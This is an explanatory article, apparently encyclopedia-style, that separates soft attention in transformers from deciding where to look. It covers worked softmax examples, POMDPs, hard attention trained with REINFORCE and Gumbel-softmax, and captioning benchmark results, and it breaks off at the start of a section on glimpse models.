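# Soft attention in transformers and attention as an action

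## What does a transformer do when it "attends", and what would deciding where to look involve?

In machine learning, attention is a method neural networks use to combine many pieces of information into one, giving each piece a weight that depends on the input. It is the central operation of the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models and the vision-language models that process both pictures and text. In psychology and ordinary speech, attention also includes turning an eye, a head or a camera towards one part of a scene. Both kinds of attention favour some information over the rest, and both can vary with the task. But a transformer weights information it has already received, while turning an eye determines which information will arrive.

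### From "attends" to "decides where to look"

Descriptions of transformers often blur this difference gradually. "The model attends to the word *river*" is harmless shorthand for saying that the network multiplies its representation of *river* by a large number. Writers can easily go from there to saying that the model "selects" the word, and then that it "decides where to look". That last phrase describes something that has several places to look and cannot see them all.

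*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) tried to fix a weakness in the translation systems of the time, which translated long sentences badly. Those systems joined two recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence word by word while keeping a running summary. The encoder compressed the source sentence into one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and the decoder produced the translation from that vector. The paper's model instead keeps a vector for every source word, called an annotation. Before producing each word of the translation, it scores every annotation, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and gives the decoder the weighted sum. On an English-to-French test, with training on sentences of up to 50 words, the new model scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with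 17.82 for the older design.

In Bahdanau and colleagues' equations, the sum runs over all the annotations, and the weighting function never gives any of them a weight of exactly zero. Yet they describe this as a choice, writing that "The decoder decides parts of the source sentence to pay attention to" and, in their introduction, that the model chooses "a subset of these vectors". Elsewhere they describe the sum more exactly as an "expected annotation", an average over the source words that the next target word might correspond to. They list as a drawback that the method needs a weight for every source word at every target word, which is 900 weights for a 30-word sentence with a 30-word translation.

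One of their examples shows why it can help not to choose a single word. The model translated "the man" as "l'homme". A rule that tied each French word to one English word would pair "l'" with "the", but "the" alone isn't enough to determine whether the French should be *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*. The weighted sum also includes "man", so the model can choose the right article.

Bahdanau and colleagues called their model RNNsearch, and in the paper they introduce "attention" as an intuitive description of the weights. In their slides for the ICLR 2015 talk, they treat attention as a category, writing that "Our alignment model is an attention mechanism". They credit Alex Graves's 2013 work on handwriting synthesis with the first differentiable version and list non-differentiable attention separately. Models that sample one item and discard the rest belong to the non-differentiable category.

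Recent texts still use the verb "decide" to describe attention. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that with attention "the decoder could then decide which of the parts" of the input were relevant, and shortly afterwards gives the mechanism as a linear combination of all the encoder's states. In the *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the match between queries and keys "decides who listens to whom". The word probably misleads no one there, since the formula is close by. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) says more plainly that the attention block "computes for each token a weighted average of all other tokens".

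Research on models that take in pictures sometimes describes attention as deciding where to look. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) had a vision-language model describe the panels of six-panel comic strips in order. They found 100 of the model's 1,152 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation) whose weights concentrated on the panel being described, then shifted to the next within a few words of the narration moving on. They write that, with no question to point it at a panel, the model "has to decide where to look on its own". The weights affect the output. When Gandikota and Bau forced those 100 heads onto a panel they chose, the model described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. But the model received the whole strip as a single image before it produced a word, so shifting the weights could not determine which panels it received.

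Some papers in the same field use more careful wording. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) asked two models to point to the places they would examine in a photograph, and noted that such models "do not literally search or freely view scenes". In *GazeVLM*, Ebouky, Carrino and colleagues (2026) call ordinary vision-language models passive and speak of decisions only for a model they trained to write down the region it will focus on. That model also encodes the entire picture first.

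### Queries, keys, values and the average

The modern form of the calculation comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who dropped the recurrent networks and built a translation system on attention. They named it the transformer. (The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Turing Post quotes, has professed surprise that this paper gets about a hundred times more notice than the one of 2014.)

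A transformer works on tokens. In text these are words or fragments of words; in a picture they stand for small patches. The network represents each token as a vector, and at every attention layer it multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get three new ones. The *query* is what the network will compare with other tokens, the *key* is what it compares the query against, and the *value* is what the token will contribute to the result. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole operation is one line:

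$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key. The product $QK^{T}$ holds the dot product of every query with every key, a single number that is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Division by $\sqrt{d}$ turns these numbers into scores. The softmax function then converts the scores $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ in each row into attention weights:

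$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for one query sum to 1. Multiplying by *V* gives the average of the values under those weights. (The same function turns up as the solution to an optimisation problem, which matters for arguments about costs.)

A small case makes this concrete. Take one query, three keys of four entries each, and dot products of 4, 2 and 0. Since $\sqrt{4}=2$, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, with a sum of 11.107, so the weights come to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Let the values be single numbers: 10, 0 and −10. The output is then

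$$0.665\times 10+0.245\times 0+0.090\times(-10)=5.75$$

The favoured item dominates the result, but the least favoured one lowers it by 0.9. If the least favoured item's score rises from 0 to 0.1, the output falls from 5.75 to 5.60. Every score, even the lowest, affects the output smoothly, so the training procedure can calculate how a slightly different weighting would have changed the error, without trying it, and adjust the matrices accordingly. This is what people mean when they say that gradients flow through soft attention, which averages all available items by their attention weights.

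Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the average from putting nearly all its weight on one item just because the vectors have many entries. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries, which gives a standard deviation of 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores would make one weight about 3,000 times the other. They suspected that without the scaling, the softmax would often end up in regions where its gradients are extremely small.

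Each such calculation is called a head. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own learned matrices, and joined their outputs. It had six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. A small feed-forward network processes each token separately between the attention steps. In a model that produces text, a mask sets the scores of future tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The model therefore cannot use a word, or anything after it, to predict that word.

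### What a low weight leaves in place

The network must compare the query with every key before it can assign any weight, because every score enters the sum at the bottom of the softmax. If a fourth item with a score of 3 is added to the example, the weight of the first drops from 0.665 to 0.237, although the first item and its key have not changed. Looking in the ordinary sense is different, since a person can glance at one of three doors without first seeing the other two.

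In *dense* attention, the network computes a score for every permitted pair of tokens, so the amount of computation also doesn't depend on the resulting weights. Vaswani and colleagues report that the computation in a self-attention layer is proportional to $n^2 d$, where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is the length of the vector representing each token. For 1,000 tokens with no mask, each head computes a million scores, whether the weights are nearly equal or concentrated on one token. Ignoring a token saves no computation in dense attention, so a low weight can't be a way of reducing how many tokens the network looks at.

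A low weight also does not remove the token. Another head in the same layer has its own matrices and may give 0.9 to the token that this head gave 0.09. Later layers can also use the token, because the transformer adds the output of each attention step to the token's existing vector instead of replacing that vector (engineers call this a residual connection). Later tokens can attend to it too. A language model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes how the query of each newly generated token attends to the keys and values of all the tokens before it. If a prompt mentions a surname in its first line and the surname gets negligible weight for two hundred tokens, its key and value are still available when a question at the end requires it.

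Soft attention does lose some information. An output of 5.75 does not reveal which values went into it, since a 10 and a 0 in the right proportions would give the same number. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge a "reduced effective resolution" from averaging, and they added multiple heads to counteract it. A token can also receive negligible weight in every head of every layer, and then it has practically no influence on the answer, much as if the model had never received it. But the token was still available to the model, so different weights would have let it influence the answer without any new observation. A driver who fails to check a mirror, by contrast, cannot find out what was in it by rearranging what she did see.

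### Three marks of a decision problem

A *decision problem* here is a situation with several options whose outcomes differ in value, where taking one option means giving up something that another would have given.

Take a driver in the middle lane of a three-lane road with a stopped lorry ahead. She can move left, move right or brake, and she has time to check one side mirror before she acts. Say the left lane is clear with probability 0.6 and the right lane, independently, with probability 0.5, and say she moves only into a lane that she has seen to be clear. Looking left then gets her past the lorry 60% of the time, and looking right 50%. So the left mirror is the better option, and it still has a price. In 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of cases there is a car on the left and none on the right, and she brakes when she could have driven on. With a view of both mirrors at once she would get past in 80%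 of cases, and the problem of where to look would be gone. (The problem of where to steer would remain.)

The driver's glance is a *look action*, an output that determines which observation a system receives next. Automated planning has a similar concept. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) distinguishes actions that change the world but provide no information from pure sensing actions, which provide information but don't change the world. It adds that actions in general need not fall neatly into one group or the other. The driver's glance doesn't either, because although it doesn't move any cars, it takes time, and the traffic keeps moving while she looks.

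If a vision-language model receives the pictures from both mirrors, one of its heads might put 0.9 of its weight on the left picture and 0.1 on the right. Other weights were possible, and some would lead to better answers than others. The third mark, that taking one option means giving up another, is doubtful. The weights must sum to one, so within that head's output the right picture loses whatever the left picture gains, and this is the strongest reason to see a choice in soft attention. But the right picture only gets a smaller share of one average. It remains in the model, available to the other heads and to every later token, while a driver has no such access to the mirror they aren't looking at. For a single pass over a fixed input, then, soft attention poses no decision problem about what to observe.

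### The situation and the system

Whether a situation poses a decision problem is a separate question from whether the consequences of selecting well or badly have shaped how the system selects, and the answers can differ.

A security camera that sweeps a car park on a timer is in a situation that has all three marks and poses a decision problem. While the camera points at the entrance, it doesn't record the far corner, and on some nights that matters. But nothing in the device responds to this problem, since the timer runs the same way however many thefts the camera misses.

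Soft attention is the opposite case. Training adjusts the matrices that produce the queries and keys only to lower the error of the final output. The scoring network in the 2014 translation model learned the same way, jointly with the rest of the model. The weights are shaped entirely by their consequences, so they unsurprisingly look purposeful, and observers use verbs like "decide". But purposeful weighting doesn't show whether the system ever had to give up one observation to get another.

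Zhang's experiment shows that models can resemble people in where they look, but it does not settle whether the models decide where to look. Zhang compared the places that the two models named with the places where people had looked in the same 4,887 photographs. Some people had searched for an object and others had viewed the scene freely in order to remember it, and the models got corresponding instructions. When the object was in the picture, the maps from Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking when told to search correlated at 0.73 with those of people who searched and at 0.15 with those of people who viewed freely. When the object was absent, so that the model could not succeed by locating it, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.19. Maps that Zhang built from the models' attention weights showed the same pattern more weakly.

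These models have evidently learned where people look for things. But each human eye movement brought one part of the scene into sharp view and left the rest blurred, whereas the models gave points as answers about a picture they already had. In the search task, the order in which the models named places matched the order of human fixations hardly better than a random shuffle. This may be because where people look next depends on what earlier looks revealed. The evidence is weak, though, because the order matched better in free viewing and a weak match could have other causes.

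### Acting on a hidden state

The standard mathematical description of problems like the driver's is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In a POMDP, an agent makes a sequence of decisions while the true state of the world is hidden, so it must infer that state from observations. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.) *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) describes the observations as ones "that the agent solicits through action", and looking is one such action.

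A POMDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of possible observations. For the driver, the states are the arrangements of cars around her, the actions include glancing, steering and braking, and an observation is what she sees in a mirror. A POMDP also has a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after an action, an observation rule, which gives the probability of each observation, and a reward rule, which assigns a value to what happens. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) adds a starting distribution over states and a discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less.

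Since the driver cannot observe the state, she has to act on a *belief*, a probability for each possible state given everything she has done and seen so far. Every observation updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the left mirror has a blind spot, so that a lane with a car in it looks empty one time in ten. She glances left and sees nothing. The probability that the left lane is clear rises from 0.6 to

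$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4\times 0.1}=0.94$$

For the right lane it stays at 0.5, because she did not look there. As *Belief-State Engine* notes, the belief is a sufficient statistic for optimal decisions, so a full record of past glances and manoeuvres would not help her choose better.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in a POMDP the situation is the belief. "Check the mirror on the side more likely to be clear" is a simple policy. If the driver puts the chance of a gap at 0.6 on the left and 0.5 on the right, she checks the left mirror. If she has just passed a car in the left lane and puts the chance of a gap there at 0.3, she checks the right. A policy can also split its probability between actions, such as 70% left and 30% right. *Affect Control Processes* (2013) states the usual aim, which is to find a policy that maximizes the expected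 discounted sum of rewards. Finding the best policy exactly is PSPACE-hard for a limited number of steps, which means no efficient general method is known. With no limit on the steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

Accounts of the POMDP differ in whether an observation can depend directly on the agent's action. In *Affect Control Processes*, the probability of an observation ω is Pr(ω | x), which depends only on the state x. An action can therefore affect what the agent sees only by changing the state, for instance the part that records which way a sensor points. *Belief-State Engine* uses Z(o | s, a), so the observation o depends on both the state s and the action a. Here a can be a look action such as "glance left" or "glance right", which give a driver different observations even when the cars are in the same positions. When a transformer makes one pass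 over a fixed prompt, its observation is the whole prompt, whatever attention weights its heads compute.

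## What changes when the model samples one input instead of averaging all of them?

Attention weights sum to one, so they can also serve as probabilities. Instead of averaging all the items, a network can use the weights to draw one at random and pass on only that one. This is a form of *hard attention*, which passes on one item or a few and discards the rest. (Some language models instead keep the highest-scoring items by a fixed rule.) A random draw looks much more like a choice than an average does. It also blocks the gradients that train soft attention, so researchers have often used a *policy gradient*, a method that makes sampled actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed. Policy gradients come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act by trial and error, but training a network with one doesn't by itself show that the network is acting.

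### One captioning model with two uses for its weights

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known comparison. It presents two versions of a network that captions photographs. In both, a pretrained image network first turns the photograph into 196 feature vectors, one for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid. A recurrent network then writes the caption one word at a time. Before each word, a small scoring network assigns a weight to each of the 196 vectors, as the 2014 translation model does for the words of a sentence.

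Both versions compute their weights in the same way. The soft version gives the recurrent network the weighted average of all 196 vectors. The hard version draws one cell, using the weights as probabilities, and gives the network only that cell's vector.

The earlier example, with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and values of 10, 0 and −10, shows what this changes. Soft attention outputs 5.75 every time. Sampling never does. It outputs 10 in about two thirds of draws, 0 in about a quarter and −10 in one draw out of eleven. The mean of these outputs is also 5.75, but their standard deviation is

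$$\sqrt{0.665\times 10^2+0.245\times 0^2+0.090\times(-10)^2-5.75^2}=\sqrt{75.5-33.1}\approx 6.5$$

Soft and hard attention can lead to different average outputs because neural networks do more than multiply their inputs by constants and add them up. Suppose the next step squares its input. Averaging first gives 5.75² = 33.1. Sampling first gives 100 if the draw is 10 or −10, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 75.5. Switching from sampling to soft attention therefore does more than remove noise, and the rest of the network may have to learn a different task.

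### Training through a random draw

Backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network, calculates how a tiny change in each score would change the output. With sampling, a tiny change in a score almost always doesn't change which input is drawn, so the output stays the same. Occasionally a different input is drawn and the output jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation provides no information about how to adjust the scores.

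Xu and colleagues treat the sequence of drawn locations as a hidden variable, *z*. Ideally they would maximise the probability of the correct caption *y* given the image features *x*, added up over every possible sequence of locations. For a ten-word caption there are 196¹⁰ such sequences, or about 8 × 10²². They maximise a lower bound instead:

$$L=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,\log p(y\mid z,x)\;\le\;\log\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z,x)$$

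The left side is an average of logarithms, and the right side is the logarithm of an average. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, the left side is never larger than the right (Jensen's inequality). The left side is useful in practice because we can estimate an average by sampling.

To learn the probabilities themselves, Xu and colleagues use REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for networks with random units. Take a single draw, where item *k* has probability $a_k$ and brings reward $R_k$. A change in the score $s_i$ changes the expected reward by

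$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\sum_k a_kR_k=\sum_k a_k\,R_k\,\frac{\partial \log a_k}{\partial s_i}$$

The right side is again an average over draws, so it can be estimated by drawing one item and multiplying its reward by the derivative of the log of its probability. This estimate is right on average. With a softmax, the derivative is $1-a_i$ with respect to the drawn item's score and $-a_i$ with respect to each other item's score, so a positive reward raises the drawn item's score and lowers the rest. In the captioning model, the reward is the log-probability that the network assigns to the correct caption given the sampled locations.

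### The two gradients side by side

In the worked example, suppose that training should make the output as large as possible. Soft attention outputs $o=\sum_j a_jv_j$, and raising the score $s_i$ changes each weight $a_j$ by $-a_ja_i$, plus an extra $a_i$ for item *i* itself. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_i}=a_iv_i-a_i\sum_j a_jv_j=a_i(v_i-o)$$

For the three items this gives 2.83, −1.41 and −1.42. Training raises the score of an item whose value is above the current average and lowers the score of one whose value is below it. In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive the same form for a complete attention head, with $v_i$ replaced by the effect of each value vector on the final error. They call it "advantage-based", after "advantage", the reinforcement learning term for how much better an action does than the average action.

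Now let the network sample, and let the reward be the sampled value itself. The expected REINFORCE gradient for $s_i$ is

$$\sum_k a_kv_k\left(\mathbf{1}[k=i]-a_i\right)=a_iv_i-a_io=a_i(v_i-o)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=i]$ is 1 if item *i* was the one drawn and 0 if not. The two gradients have the same expectation. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, goes as far as to say that backpropagation through soft attention is "mathematically identical" to an advantage-based policy gradient.

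REINFORCE gives the same gradient as soft attention on average, but the two methods need different information. Soft attention uses all three values in one pass and computes the gradient for the first score exactly, as 2.83. REINFORCE uses only the value of the item it draws, so 91% of draws don't use the third item's value. Its estimate for the first score is 3.35 if it draws the first item, 0 if it draws the second and 6.65 if it draws the third. Over many draws, these estimates average 2.83 with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so it takes roughly 170 draws to bring the standard error down to 5% of the gradient.

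The match also depends on the reward being the sampled value. If the next step squares its input and the goal is to make the square large, soft attention lowers the third item's score (gradient −16.3), because its value of −10 pulls the average towards zero. Sampling raises the score (expected gradient 2.2), because −10 and 10 have the same square. In backpropagation, each item's credit is the slope of the square at the current average times the item's value, which gives 115, 0 and −115. A policy gradient uses the reward from passing on that item alone, which gives 100, 0 and 100. Litman's identity still holds if the backpropagation credits are treated as the rewards, but no run of the network produces those rewards.

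### Three ways to quieten the estimate

Noisy gradients make training slow, and Xu and colleagues took several steps to reduce the noise. Their final rule for updating the network's parameters *W*, averaged over the samples they draw, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\approx\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid z,x)}{\partial W}+\lambda_r\big(\log p(y\mid z,x)-b\big)\frac{\partial\log p(z\mid x)}{\partial W}+\lambda_e\frac{\partial H[z]}{\partial W}$$

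The first term is ordinary backpropagation, since everything after the draw is smooth. The second is REINFORCE with a *baseline b* subtracted from the reward. The baseline is a running average of earlier rewards, updated at each step to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the newest reward. Subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient, because the derivatives of the log-probabilities average to zero over the draws.

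The worked example shows why a baseline can matter. If we add 100 to each of the three values, making them 110, 100 and 90, the soft gradient doesn't change. But the standard deviation of the REINFORCE estimate for the first score rises from 1.9 to about 48, because every sampled value is now large and positive. Subtracting the mean, 105.75, reduces it to 2.6. A baseline doesn't always help. The original values were already centred on zero, and subtracting their mean would have made the estimate slightly noisier. A baseline is more useful for the log-probabilities of whole captions, which are always negative and can be far below zero.

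The third term rewards high entropy *H*, meaning probabilities spread over many cells. The last step is not in the formula. For each image, with probability one half, Xu and colleagues replaced the sampled location with its expected value, the soft average, so they trained their hard model as a soft one about half the time.

### The captioning scores of 2015

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on three sets of captioned photographs: Flickr8k (8,000 images), Flickr30k (30,000), and COCO (about 83,000). BLEU-1 measures single-word matches between the generated and human captions, and BLEU-4 also counts matching runs of up to four words.

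| Dataset | Attention | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | Soft | 67 | 44.8 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| Flickr8k | Hard | 67 | 45.7 | 31.4 | 21.3 |
| Flickr30k | Soft | 66.7 | 43.4 | 28.8 | 19.1 |
| Flickr30k | Hard | 66.9 | 43.9 | 29.6 | 19.9 |
| COCO | Soft | 70.7 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 24.3 |
| COCO | Hard | 71.8 | 50.4 | 35.7 | 25.0 |

The hard version matched or beat the soft version on every BLEU score. On METEOR, another measure of caption quality, it was ahead on Flickr8k, slightly behind on Flickr30k and behind by 0.86 on COCO. These 2015 results are now of historical interest, and they did not isolate the effect of sampling because the two versions also differed in other ways. The soft version had a penalty that encouraged it to spread its attention evenly over the picture over the course of each caption, and a learned gate that could turn down the visual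 input. Half of the hard version's training used soft attention.

That half share may have mattered a lot. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023) trained captioning models of the same kind on COCO, with equal computing time for each method. Soft attention scored 20.9 on BLEU-4, hard attention scored 10.4, and training with soft attention before switching to hard attention scored 20.4. They describe the hard model of 2015 as in effect such a mixture. Their experiment differs from the original in other ways, so it can't prove that the soft half made the hard model perform well, but it does make hard attention's lead in 2015 weak evidence for sampling.

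### Summing over every location

Hard attention usually does worse than soft attention, which could be because picking one item is a bad way to use the input or because random draws make training hard. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018) found a way to separate these explanations in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*. Like Xu and colleagues, they treat the location as a hidden variable. But they choose tasks where the network can avoid sampling by making a prediction from every location and averaging the predictions, weighted by the probability of each location.

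Write $x_i$ for the features of item *i*, $a_i$ for its weight and $f(\cdot)$ for the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Training can then maximise one of these quantities:

$$\text{soft: }\log f\Big(\sum_i a_ix_i\Big)\qquad \text{exact sum: }\log\sum_i a_if(x_i)\qquad \text{hard: }\sum_i a_i\log f(x_i)$$

The soft objective blends the inputs and makes one prediction. The exact sum blends the predictions. The hard objective, the lower bound from above, blends the logarithms of the predictions, and the difference this makes can be large. Suppose that the correct answer has probability 0.9 judging from the first item, 0.5 from the second and 0.01 from the third, with the usual weights. The exact sum gives the correct answer a probability of 0.72, whose logarithm is −0.33. The hard objective comes to −0.65, as if the probability were only 0.52, and the third item, with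 9% of the weight, accounts for almost two thirds of the penalty. (These numbers don't determine the soft objective, since it depends on what the network predicts from the blend.)

Deng and colleagues compared the objectives on translating German to English and answering questions about pictures. All the models for a task had the same architecture and number of parameters. For the hard objective, they trained one model by sampling a single location at a time and another by computing the exact average over all locations, which they called enumeration.

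| Training objective | Translation, BLEU | Translation, perplexity | Picture questions, score | Entropy of the weights (translation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 32.77 | 7.17 | 58.93 | 1.24 |
| Exact sum | 33.29 | 6.34 | 60.33 | 0.82 |
| Hard, enumerated | 31.40 | 7.37 | 57.60 | 0.05 |
| Hard, sampled | 31.00 | 7.38 | 56.30 | 0.07 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the correct next word, so lower is better. An entropy near zero means nearly all the weight is on one word.

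In translation, removing the random draws from hard attention gained 0.4 BLEU, and replacing its objective, a lower bound, with the exact sum gained another 1.9. So most of the deficit came from the lower bound rather than noise, which is also how Deng and colleagues interpret it. Noise accounted for more of the gap on questions about pictures, about 1.3 of the 4 points between the sampled model and the exact sum. The exact sum beat soft attention on both tasks, though by only half a BLEU point in translation, so a network can do well under the assumption that a single item is responsible for the answer.

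The entropies fit this explanation. For a given input, the hard objective is a weighted average, so it reaches its best value when all the weight is on one item. The exact sum can reach a better value when the weight is spread out, if different items account for different answers that might be correct.

Exact sums take a lot of computation because the network has to run its prediction step once for every item. Deng and colleagues therefore also tried a tighter lower bound, called variational attention. During training, a second network uses both the input and the correct output to estimate where the relevant item probably was. With one sampled location at a time, this reached 33.30 BLEU, matching the exact sum. In the picture task, however, it scored 57.52, below soft attention. It also needed soft attention as the baseline for its policy gradient, and Deng and colleagues doubted that it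 would scale to transformers, where a translation model at the time made the equivalent of 150 attention queries for every word.

Even the models that Deng and colleagues trained with sampling made a prediction from every location at test time and added up the predictions. A network can only do this if it has the features of every location.

### Why the objectives learn at different speeds

Vashisht and Ramaswamy studied the same three objectives on puzzles where they knew the relevant item. In one puzzle, each example has five small photographs. One photograph shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the other four show things from seven other categories. The label is "car", "plane" or "bird", with no indication of which photograph it refers to. A *focus* network weights the five photographs and a *classification* network predicts the label. The two networks learn together from the labels alone.

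After training on 10,000 examples, accuracy was 63.3% with the hard objective, 75.3% with the soft one and 77.9% with the exact sum. With twenty photographs per example, it was 42.1%, 65.2% and 71.0%, respectively. This ranking did not hold in every test. In a version with more categories and twenty photographs, soft attention scored 72.2%, the exact sum 69.0% and hard attention 8.2%. In one test on labelling hate speech, hard attention scored 54.3% and soft attention 51.6%.

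To see why, Vashisht and Ramaswamy held the focus network fixed, so that it always gave the relevant photograph a chosen share of the weight, and studied how the classification network learned. If that share is 40%, soft attention gives the classification network a blend of photographs in which the car is still faintly visible. The network can learn to recognise cars in such blends and bring its error close to zero. After that, a sharper focus would hardly reduce the error, so further training changes the focus network little. Soft attention therefore learns quickly at first, but its weights stay spread across the photographs.

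With the hard objective and the same 40%, the classification network sees clean photographs, but 60% of the time it must predict "car" from a photograph of something else, such as a frog. No classifier can do that reliably, so it learns little at first and gives the focus network hardly any signal. Once the focus is moderately good, the incentive to improve it grows, and the weights end up either near 1 on the right photograph or stuck near the starting point. With the exact sum, the incentive starts strong and weakens only slowly. This is why Vashisht and Ramaswamy propose training with soft attention first and hard attention afterwards. With five photographs, the network gave a high score to both the right photograph and the right label in 37.1% of test examples with soft attention, 37.8% with hard attention and 59.0% with the two in sequence.

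A concentrated attention map therefore partly reflects the model's training objective. In both studies, the hard-attention models concentrated their weights more than the soft-attention models did, and they were often less accurate.

### Backpropagation through a discrete selection

Policy gradients are not the only way to train a network that selects one item. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from an old trick for drawing a random item. Take a random number *u* between 0 and 1 for each item, compute the noise $g=-\log(-\log u)$, add it to the logarithm of the item's probability and pick the item with the largest total. This picks each item exactly as often as its probability requires. All the randomness now sits in the noise, and the only step that blocks gradients is picking the largest. Jang and colleagues replace that step with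 a softmax:

$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log a_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log a_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The number τ, the *temperature*, sets how close the result is to a real selection. In the worked example, adding the noise to the original scores of 2, 1 and 0 gives the same result as adding it to the logarithms of the weights, because the two differ only by a constant. If the random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, and the second item, whose value is 0, is selected. At τ = 1, the softened weights are 0.311, 0.616 and 0.073, and the output is 2.38. At τ = 0.1, they are 0.001, 0.999 and nearly zero, and the output is 0.01. Lowering the temperature brings the result closer to a true draw but makes the gradients noisier. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

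Some systems need to select a single item even during training. The *straight-through* method passes the selected item forward unchanged, then computes gradients in the backward pass as if the selection were a smooth operation. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) introduced the name for units that output 0 or 1, where the method copies the gradient across the random step. The literature has used the name for more than one estimator, as *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Jang and colleagues combine the method with their softmax, so that the forward pass uses the winning item and the backward pass uses the softened weights. In the example, the output would be exactly 0, and the gradients for the scores at τ = 1 would be 2.37, −1.46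 and −0.90. REINFORCE without a baseline would give a zero gradient for this draw, because the reward was zero.

The gradient is biased because it belongs to a slightly different network from the one that ran. *MuProp* (2015) describes the simple straight-through estimator as working well in practice, but reports that an unbiased method did significantly better on certain tasks. Researchers still use biased methods where they are convenient. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the Gumbel version to fit simulations in which one of several reactions happens at each step, and reports that it optimises effectively.

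No method is best on every task. When Jang and colleagues trained networks with random ten-way units to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit, Gumbel-softmax had an error of 59.0, its straight-through version 59.7 and REINFORCE 73.1. But in the variational translation model of Deng and colleagues, REINFORCE with a soft-attention baseline did better than Gumbel-softmax, with a perplexity of 6.17 against 6.51.

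To compute the attention gradients of 2.37, −1.46 and −0.90, the network needs the values of all three items, including the two it did not pass forward. REINFORCE needs only the reward and the probability of the item drawn, so it also suits systems that don't have the values of the items they didn't choose.

### A policy gradient without any search for information

The captioning model used REINFORCE because a random draw has no useful gradient, which is true whether or not the draw brings in information. Bengio and colleagues studied the same estimator for units that switch parts of a network on and off to save computation, where the draw brings in no information.

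In the hard version of the captioning model, the image network computes all 196 feature vectors before the model generates the first word. Xu and colleagues set the recurrent network's initial state from the average of these vectors, and the scoring network computes each cell's weight using that cell's features. The model has therefore processed every cell before it samples one, whereas a driver has to choose a mirror without knowing what it will show.

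Sampling adds no information about the picture and discards some. The recurrent network gets one vector, when it could have had an average of all 196 or, with more computation, a prediction from each. If the model samples the cell with the dog's head, it has to write the next word without the cell that shows the lead. Within that one step, hard attention is closer to a decision problem than soft attention is. But the designers imposed this restriction, and they could remove it without taking another photograph. The vector for the lead is also still in memory when the model writes the following word.

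Saving computation can be a good reason to accept such a loss. *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) argues that this saving requires hard attention, because soft attention has to examine every location in an image. Hard attention does save computation when a network selects a location first and processes only that one, as glimpse models do. The captioning model had already computed all 196 vectors before sampling, so sampling saved almost no computation. REINFORCE can train both kinds of network, so telling them apart requires checking whether the features of the unchosen locations were computed.

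## What changes when the model sees only the places it looks at?

A glimpse model, unlike the hard captioning model, selects a location first and processes only that part of the picture, so its choice determines what information it can get from the picture. This makes the choice a look action, like the driver's glance at a mirror.

### A small window on a handwritten digit

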